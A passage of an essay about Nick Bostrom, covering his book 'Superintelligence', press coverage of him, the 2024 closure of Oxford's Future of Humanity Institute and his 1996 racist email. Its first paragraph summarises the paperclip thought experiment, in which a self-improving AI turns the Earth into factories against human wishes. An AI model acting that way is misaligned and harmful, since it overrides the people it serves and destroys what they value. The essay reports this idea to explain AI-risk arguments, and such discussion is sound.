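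Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks at the time, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known illustration of the danger is a machine told to increase a factory's paperclip output. If it can improve itself, it keeps getting better at the task and eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom argues that engineers would have to make the machine want what people want, because knowing what they want isn't the same as wanting it too. This is his answer to the common objection that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it.

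The 2018 feature on transhumanism would have benefited from including him. He would have shown readers that some of the people keenest to merge with machines were also among those most afraid of them. Readers get only a hint of this tension from Musk's single appearance.

The Observer had already published a long interview with Bostrom, "We are like small children playing with a bomb", in June 2016. It is sometimes mistaken for McKie's work but is by Tim Adams. Bostrom told Adams that he expected people largely to ignore the danger, which would arrive "gradually and seamlessly without us really addressing it". *An Inferior Intelligence Will Always Depend On A Superior One*, on the blog Afflictor, quotes the passage. The line about the bomb comes from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, where he describes people facing "the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and the Financial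 Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes it from there. No article by McKie about Bostrom or FHI was found.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring in late 2020. Ough reports that staff invented a unit of bureaucracy called the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails needed to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

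In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was likely to release it. The email damaged the institute's reputation, but it cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

Most of this account comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment. The university told Ough only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work.
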